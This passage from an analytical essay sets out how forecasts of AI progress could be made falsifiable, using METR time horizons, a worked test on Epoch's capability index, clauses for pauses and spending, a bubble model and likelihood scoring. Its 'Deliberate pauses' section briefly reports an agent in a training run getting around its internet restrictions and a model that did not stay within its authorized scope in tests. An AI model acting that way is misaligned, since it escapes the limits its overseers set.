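where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling becomes a fourteen-month one.

They checked part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. Ten times the training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relation was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening among the largest models. They call the evidence limited. Adding human researchers to their theoretical model changes the result only slightly, because halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

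The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon lags behind and more of its growth comes after the slowdown begins.

The model assumed a constant seven-month doubling time, but after early 2024 horizons grew about tenfold a year, and *METR Time Horizons* found no matching acceleration in compute. If reasoning training caused this, a new paradigm increased c, so laboratories got more progress from the same growth in compute, which would support one part of the stacked S-curve thesis. The faster growth also means that month-long tasks could arrive before 2028, in which case a later shortage of compute would delay a more distant milestone.

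Whitfill and colleagues also left out of their model the possibility that AI systems speed up research by doing it themselves. METR now attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI, though with wide uncertainty, and is sure that faster growth in compute did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the older model may still describe progress fairly well once spending stops rising so fast.

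A slowdown of this kind would look the same on METR's chart as the end of a paradigm. The stacked S-curve thesis would fail a test based on the slope even if researchers had found a good successor but could not afford to scale it up. A proponent who wants to exclude that case has to state beforehand the rate of growth in compute below which the forecast no longer applies.

### A sceptic's date in 2030

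In spring 2025, a sceptic on the EA Forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that it would "still not be imminent". People can check the first prediction on that date if they agree on what AGI is. The second is much harder to check because it concerns what will happen after the deadline.

The sceptic's post relied partly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy but on which the leading models of the day scored close to zero. The sceptic called it a low bar and said that failure to clear it over the next several years would indicate slow progress. Scores have since risen steeply, which by that standard is evidence of progress, though the sceptic also said that even a perfect score would not show that a system was AGI.

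During the discussion, another participant offered to bet up to $10,000 on large-scale outcomes such as unemployment, economic growth or energy use. The sceptic preferred to measure the extra profit businesses earn by using AI, excluding the revenue of companies that sell it. This metric would be useful because it is hard to raise by training models specifically to do well on it. But the sceptic did not propose a number for 2030, and reliable figures were scarce.

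### Who fixed the metric, the slope and the gap

The table sorts the forecasts by the three parts of a falsification criterion.

| Forecast | Metric | Slope or level | Maximum gap | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, single S-curve | METR's 50% horizon | Ceiling of about 200 minutes (implied) | None | Failed in February |
| Ge and colleagues, two S-curves | METR's 50% horizon | Ceiling of about ten hours (implied) | None | Probably failed by May |
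| *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* | None | None | None; 22 per cent chance of ending within two years | Open until 2028 |
| *New Paradigms Won't Save You* | None | The old rate | A few months | Condition not yet met |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* | Length of software tasks | One month by 2030 | None | Ahead of schedule |
| Cotra, January version | METR's 50% horizon | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | None | Past 15 hours, then unmeasurable |
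| *AI 2027* | 80% horizon, among others | Four hours by the end of 2025 | None | A few months late |
| *METR Time Horizons* | METR's 50% horizon | Seven-month doubling in 2027 | None | Open |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's horizon | One month in 2033 | None | Open; early growth faster than assumed |
| Toby Ord | None | Slower from 2027 | None | Open |
| The EA Forum sceptic | None | No AGI by 2030 | None | Open |

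Only Alexander said how long progress could stall before he would give up his forecast, and he did not choose a metric. The forecasters who chose one predicted a level or a slope but set no such limit. That was reasonable for most of them, since they were predicting how capable models would be on a certain date, not how progress would recover from a stall.

On METR's measure, most forecasts whose dates had passed by the spring of 2026 were too low, with *AI 2027* as the main exception. This is a poor record for people who predicted an early plateau, but the misses should not count as many separate failures because they reflect one run of good results on closely related measures.

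All of these results come from a period when reasoning training was already driving progress. They show that one paradigm lasted longer, or improved faster, than several informed people expected. None of them tested whether a new paradigm would replace a stalled one within a stated time. Alexander's figure of a few months would test that part of the thesis if he tied it to a metric.

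## A worked test with a metric, a slope and a maximum gap

The example criterion below applies the three parts to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Two people who disagree about AI progress could change any of the criterion's numbers before the window opens.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | New paradigms will keep AI capability rising at about its recent pace |
| Metric | The highest general ECI score of any model released by a given date |
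| Version | The Bayesian version of November 2026, with both scores read from the edition current on the day of judgement |
| Baseline slope | 14 points a year |
| Window | 1 January 2027 to 1 July 2028 |
| Failure | A rise of less than 10.5 points, which is half the baseline pace |
| Margin | If the rise is within one point of 10.5, the window runs six months longer and the required rise becomes 14 |
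| Data source | Epoch AI's public table, which both parties save on the first and last days |
| Judge | A named person with no stake in the result |
| Date of judgement | 1 October 2028, which gives Epoch time to score models released in June |

The slope comes from Epoch AI, whose straight-line fit to record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier, non-reasoning models. Epoch introduced the Bayesian method on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so the slope should barely change. The parties should still recalculate the slope before they start.

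The word "general" matters because Epoch also publishes separate indexes for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the general index and a record 170 on the mathematics index, but its 164 on the software index was below the 167 that Claude Fable 5.1 already had.

A pass would be weak evidence of whether models can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

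Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. If that is still the record on 1 January, a pass needs 184.5 by July 2028. A new record before 1 January would raise the starting score and the threshold by the same amount. Epoch's trend line reaches only 170 on 1 January, so the proponent starts from an unusually high score. A model exactly on the line in July 2028 would clear the threshold by about six points, instead of 10.5 if the test started from the line. But starting from the line would lower the threshold to 180.5, and the index could then pass while rising little more than four points a year from 174.

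If the index rose at the full pace for nine of the 18 months, it would gain 10.5 points even if it stood still for the other nine. The maximum gap is therefore nine months with no gain, or longer if the index keeps rising slowly. That is long enough for the few months of confusion that Scott Alexander describes, but too short for the plateaus that AI Impacts found in other technologies, most of which lasted more than ten years.

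### The same rule in 2023 and 2025

GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, scored 125.8 in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index. Over the next 12 months, the record rose by 1.1 points. The thesis would have failed a test with a 12-month window, which requires a rise of 7 points. By 12 September 2024, when OpenAI previewed its first reasoning models, the total rise had reached 10.8 points. An 18-month window requires 10.5, so the thesis passed that test two days before the deadline.

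The thesis fails the 18-month test on the edition of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI now gives GPT-4 126.19 and o1-mini, the better of the two previewed models, 136.64. The rise of 10.45 is 0.05 below the threshold. GPT-4's 90 per cent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so neither the pass nor the failure means much. The specification includes a one-point margin for results this close.

| Starting point and baseline slope | Window | Rise needed | Rise, earlier edition | Rise, September 2026 edition | Result |
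|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 points a year | 12 months | 7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | Fail |
| GPT-4, 14 points a year | 18 months | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.45 | Pass, then fail |
| GPT-4, 8 points a year | 12 months | 4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | Fail |
| GPT-4, 8 points a year | 18 months | 6 | 10.8 | 10.45 | Pass |
| GPT-5, 14 points a year | 12 months | 7 | – | 12.5 | Pass |

The slope of 8 points a year is the pace Epoch AI measured before April 2024. At this slope, the thesis still fails the 12-month test but now passes the 18-month test comfortably. That pass depends on the new paradigm. Without the two reasoning models, the record in mid-September 2024 would have been Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, only 3.8 points above GPT-4, and the thesis would have failed even at the slower slope.

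The later period is much less dramatic. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the test required a score of 157 within 12 months, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level in seven. By early September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the index had gained 16 to 19 points in 13 months, depending on the edition, while the test required only 7.5. Reasoning models set every record in that period, so the result supports the claim about pace but doesn't test whether a new paradigm takes over when an old one slows.

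### False alarms and late detection

A proponent could reasonably call the March 2024 failure a false alarm, because growth resumed within six months and was faster than before. But someone deciding in March 2024 whether to plan for rapid progress could not have known that it would. A shorter window detects a real stall sooner, but it also produces more false alarms from ordinary pauses.

Suppose the parties check the index every month, looking back over a window of W months, and its steady growth slows to a fraction f of its old pace. They would catch the stall after W / (2 × (1 − f)) months, when the rise over the window falls below half the baseline. The last column applies the rule at 14 points a year to every window that starts with GPT-4 or later, using the September 2026 edition.

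| Window | Delay if growth stops | Delay if growth falls to a quarter | Failures from 2023 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 8 months | March to September 2024 |
| 18 months | 9 months | 12 months | September to December 2024, by 0.05 points |
| 24 months | 12 months | 16 months | None |

If growth falls to exactly half, the rule never detects it on any window.

GPT-4 is an awkward starting point because its score was about three points above the line that Epoch later fitted through the non-reasoning models, which makes the following year look flat. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top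 at about seven weeks. A 12-month window now contains several records instead of one. From September 2024 to August 2026, the smallest 12-month rise was 11.5 points, so a 12-month test would have raised no false alarms. It might raise them again if competition weakened.

This test was built in hindsight. Neither the index nor the slope of 14 points a year existed in March 2023. The slope of 8 draws partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch says have high uncertainty. Someone who has already seen the table and sets the maximum gap at 18 months can get a pass or a failure by choosing the edition. The exercise shows how the rule behaves, but the passes should not count as evidence for the thesis.

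A proponent may also have good reason to object that 18 months is too short. Narrow S-curves spaced three years apart produce slow stretches of up to 22 months even when every successor arrives on time. A proponent who expects this pattern should ask for a 36-month window and accept waiting until 2030 for the answer.

### When the index saturates or changes

Epoch AI says the ECI has no maximum, but it still depends on benchmarks that the best models sometimes fail. The 90 per cent interval around the record score was 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Part of that increase comes from how Epoch fixes the scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uncertainty grows with distance from those two models. If the interval is wider than ten points on the day of judgement, the judge should declare the test void, because the interval is then nearly as wide as the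 rise the test requires.

A void result counts for neither side, unless both parties named a replacement metric beforehand, with a required slope of its own.

Revisions are more likely than saturation. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's account and 169 in the November edition. Taking the starting score from one edition and the final score from the other would change the measured rise by three points, up or down, which is more than a quarter of the rise needed. Using both scores from the same edition avoids this error.

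The rival index from the company Artificial Analysis is a stronger warning. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. Two months later the newer Fable 5.2 led the same index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The top score fell even though the best model had not become worse, because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index, and the two scores can't be compared.

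Epoch also says it may revisit the two models that fix the ECI's scale. The parties can allow for this by stating the threshold as a percentage of the distance between those models' scores. That distance is now 20 points, so the required rise of 10.5 points is 52.5 per cent of it, and that percentage would still apply if Epoch changed the numbers on the scale.

### Growth faster than the forecast

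Suppose the index rises by 40 points in the 18 months. If successors caused the rise, they have kept up, but anyone who claimed a constant exponential was wrong. The specification sets only a lower limit. To test for a constant slope, the parties also need an upper limit, such as one and a half times the baseline pace, or 31.5 points over the window.

The upper limit matters because a forecast of a constant 8 points a year would have failed by being too low. It allows a rise of at most 18 points over 18 months, and the record rose by 23.5 between mid-March 2024 and mid-September 2025. A forecaster who relied on the old slope would have been as badly misled as one who expected a plateau, even though most people would have called the outcome a success for exponential growth.

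The result also depends on the metric. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, but not on WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, a setting that recent training has not focused on, and Epoch had only a year of earlier data for it. A constant slope could therefore have passed the test on WeirdML V2 and failed it on the ECI.

### Whether anyone must name the successor

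Kurzweil named his sixth paradigm and was wrong about it, but the price of computing kept falling. A proponent who had to name the next paradigm could make the same mistake and still be right about the pace. The specification therefore doesn't require a name, and naming one doesn't count toward passing. If the index rises by five points, the thesis fails no matter how many companies have announced a new paradigm.

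An old paradigm can keep the index rising unaided, so the judge should report succession separately from a pass, using a comparison agreed in advance. One workable rule is to remove every model that uses the new method and check whether the remaining models would have failed the test. By that rule, the earlier edition shows a succession in September 2024, when the index rose 10.8 points with reasoning models included and only about four without them.

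The comparison stops working once everyone adopts the new method. Epoch's classification treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the older series ends in February 2025. OpenAI's pretraining figures would help the judge see which paradigm is improving, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has called on other companies to publish theirs. If the record rises enough but nobody can identify a successor paradigm, progress has kept the predicted pace, but it remains open whether a new paradigm was responsible.

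### Deliberate pauses

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A proponent could rightly say that such events don't show whether a successor was available.

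They made little difference to the record, however. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and announced the next version in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) dates that release to 17 November, 75 days later. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise about three points in that time. Anthropic had already raised the record with Fable 5.2 eight days before OpenAI's November release. The ECI follows whichever company is ahead, so one company's pause is a weak explanation for a flat index.

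A shelved model doesn't count, however capable, because nobody outside the company can test it and Epoch requires at least four benchmark results to give a score. This rule keeps a proponent from citing a secret model as the missing successor.

A pause by all the leading companies would be different, and it is no longer far-fetched. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1* describes a letter in which more than 1,290 employees of frontier laboratories asked for the tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. *AI #197* reports that by December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on pacing the frontier. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, might not raise the record during a joint pause, at least at first. Epoch AI finds that their best models have trailed the leading closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

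The clock should stop on any day when every company that set one of the last three records has publicly suspended frontier training. The companies must have announced the suspension at the time, because a company with a disappointing model could otherwise claim afterwards that it had delayed out of caution. The parties should also cap the extension, perhaps at six months, and void the test beyond that. Anyone forecasting what AI will do in 2028, regardless of the cause, should leave this clause out and let a pause count as a failure.

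### A fall in spending

A fall in spending is a harder excuse to judge, because investors may stop paying just when a paradigm stops delivering, as with particle accelerators. If the clause excused every fall in spending, it would excuse the case the test is meant to detect.

The parties could use Epoch's estimate of new AI computing capacity, which Bogaart and colleagues say has doubled every nine months since 2024. If the doubling time rises above 18 months before the index slows, the judge records that the condition was not met and declares neither side right. If the index slows first, the claim still fails. Share prices are too volatile to use instead. thezvi mentions a sharp market drop in November 2026, but such a drop matters to the test only if companies then install fewer chips.

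Even this clause may favor the proponent too much. Growth in quarterly capacity additions slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, over the same period that the ECI sped up.

### The same test for someone who predicts a plateau

The claim that "AI progress will level off" can't be tested without a date, and neither can the claim that "a successor will arrive." A fair criterion for a plateau is a rise of less than 5.25 points, a quarter of the baseline pace, on the same metric over the same window. If the rise is between a quarter and a half of the baseline pace, both forecasts are wrong.

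| Record on 1 July 2028, starting from 174 | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 179.25 | The plateau forecast passes and the stacked S-curve thesis fails |
| 179.25 to 183.5 | Both fail |
| 183.5 to 185.5 | The plateau forecast fails, and the thesis gets six more months |
| 185.5 to 205.5 | The thesis passes |
| Above 205.5 | The thesis passes, but a constant slope of 14 points a year fails |

Anyone who predicts a plateau has to accept the same clauses. If a joint pause would have excused a missed forecast of exponential progress, it can't count as a plateau either. A forecaster who makes an exception for "significant breakthroughs", as Ge and colleagues did, must define that term in advance. If a sceptic moves the predicted plateau from 2028 to 2030, the 2028 forecast counts as a miss and the 2030 one as a new forecast.

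On GPT-4's record, someone who had predicted a plateau in March 2023 would have won at 12 months and lost at 18.

### Runchey's demand, and a model of bubbles

The blogger Matt Runchey has pressed forecasters to do something like this. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, he asks, as he did in an earlier reply to Alexander, why more people don't demand models with failure conditions set in advance. He complains that METR has committed to an exponential and a doubling rate, but hasn't said what observation would make it abandon the exponential instead of adjusting the rate.

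The complaint is fair. His remedy is to borrow a model of financial bubbles by Didier Sornette, the physicist whose work on repeating patterns also helps to explain the ripple in a stack of S-curves. Applied to AI, a standard form of it is

H(t) = A + B × (tc − t)^m + D × (tc − t)^m × cos(ω × ln(tc − t) − φ).

Runchey takes H as the logarithm of METR's time horizon for illustration. The important parameters are tc, m and ω; the others, A, B, D and φ, only fit the curve to the data.

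The critical date, tc, is when the present pattern of growth must end. If a fit placed tc between 2028 and 2030, and the pattern continued past the end of 2030, the model would have failed.

The exponent m determines how growth behaves as tc approaches. In the table, the time horizon doubles ten times in the four years before tc, and the oscillation is left out.

| Exponent m | Doublings in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
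|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

At m = 1, the model is METR's ordinary exponential. When m is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up towards the critical date, and Runchey would take the idea of a coming break seriously in this range. He describes m = 1.5 as rapid growth without such a break, but in the formula growth slows down at that value. He also says the time horizon stops being a finite number at the critical date, but for any m between 0 and 1, the formula gives a finite horizon and an infinite growth rate on that date.

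The frequency, ω, sets the timing of a series of spurts and pauses that come closer together. Each cycle ends when the time left until tc has shrunk by a factor of e^(2π/ω). According to Runchey, Sornette usually finds ω between 6 and 8 in financial crashes, which gives a factor between 2.2 and 2.8. With ω at 7 and a critical date at the start of 2029, a cycle that began in 2019 would end in late 2024, and the next two would end in spring 2027 and spring 2028. Runchey suggests that AI companies might produce this pattern by alternating between races to release and periods of consolidation. Evenly spaced cycles would count against his proposal, and so would paradigms arriving at a constant interval. It therefore tests something closer to Kurzweil's accelerating version than to the plain stacked S-curve thesis.

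Runchey did not fit this formula, and he says the data cover too short a period for it. METR's original series runs from 2019 to May 2026, only about one and a half cycles, with very few models in the early years of the first cycle. Ge and colleagues had 15 record-setting models, and this formula has seven parameters. The usual error in a time horizon is about one doubling, which is enough to hide a moderate pause or make one appear where there was none.

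He did commit to dropping the hypothesis for this metric, and to saying so in writing, if a competent analyst fits the model within twelve months and finds either m outside the range from 0 to 1 or no significant oscillation. Few people in the debate have offered as much. But the commitment depends on someone else fitting the model, and with so little data an analyst would probably find no significant oscillation even if one existed.

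A model can fail a test without having a critical date in its formula. An analyst can refit the bubble model every month and let the date shift, just as METR can adjust its doubling time. A written threshold and deadline prevent this in both cases, and an analyst can set them for a plain exponential too.

### Scoring forecasts by likelihood

A pass-or-fail rule discards information because it treats a rise of 12 points the same as one of 30, and a rise of nine the same as none. Statisticians would ask each side for a full probability distribution over the possible results, then compare how much probability each side gave to the actual result.

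Suppose three people forecast the record for 1 July 2028, starting from 174. The first expects the full pace, the second half the pace and the third a near-plateau, so they centre their forecasts on 195, 184.5 and 177 respectively. Each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. An observer who began with equal confidence in all three would end up as follows.

| Record | Pass-or-fail result for the thesis | Full pace | Half pace | Near-plateau |
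|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 | Fail | under 1% | 19% | 81% |
| 182 | Fail | 2% | 58% | 40% |
| 187 | Pass | 21% | 68% | 10% |
| 195 | Pass | 90% | 10% | under 1% |

At 187 the thesis passes, even though that result is about three times as likely under the half-pace forecast as under the full-pace one. A lenient threshold makes the thesis less likely to fail through bad luck, but it also means a narrow pass can be evidence against the thesis. Comparing the likelihoods shows this and removes the sharp cutoff at 10.5 points, which made the verdict on GPT-4 depend on a twentieth of a point.

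The result also depends on how wide a spread each forecaster gives. A record of 195 favours the full pace over half pace by nine to one if the standard deviation is five points, but by less than two to one if it is ten. Most forecasters who have written about AI plateaus have never stated a spread, so they can't be scored this way.

Epoch is an exception because it used data from 1 September 2026 to publish a 90 per cent range for the next record on each date. The range for 9 November was about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 that day, at the top of the range. Under the one-sided rule, this is a good result for the thesis. If forecasts are compared by likelihood, it is also some evidence against a constant pace of 14 points a year. A forecast of twice that pace from June would have been centred almost exactly on 174 and, with the same spread, would have made the score about nine times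 as likely. But the faster forecast was constructed after the event, Epoch had changed its scoring method five days before, and the score is a single data point, as Bogaart and colleagues say.
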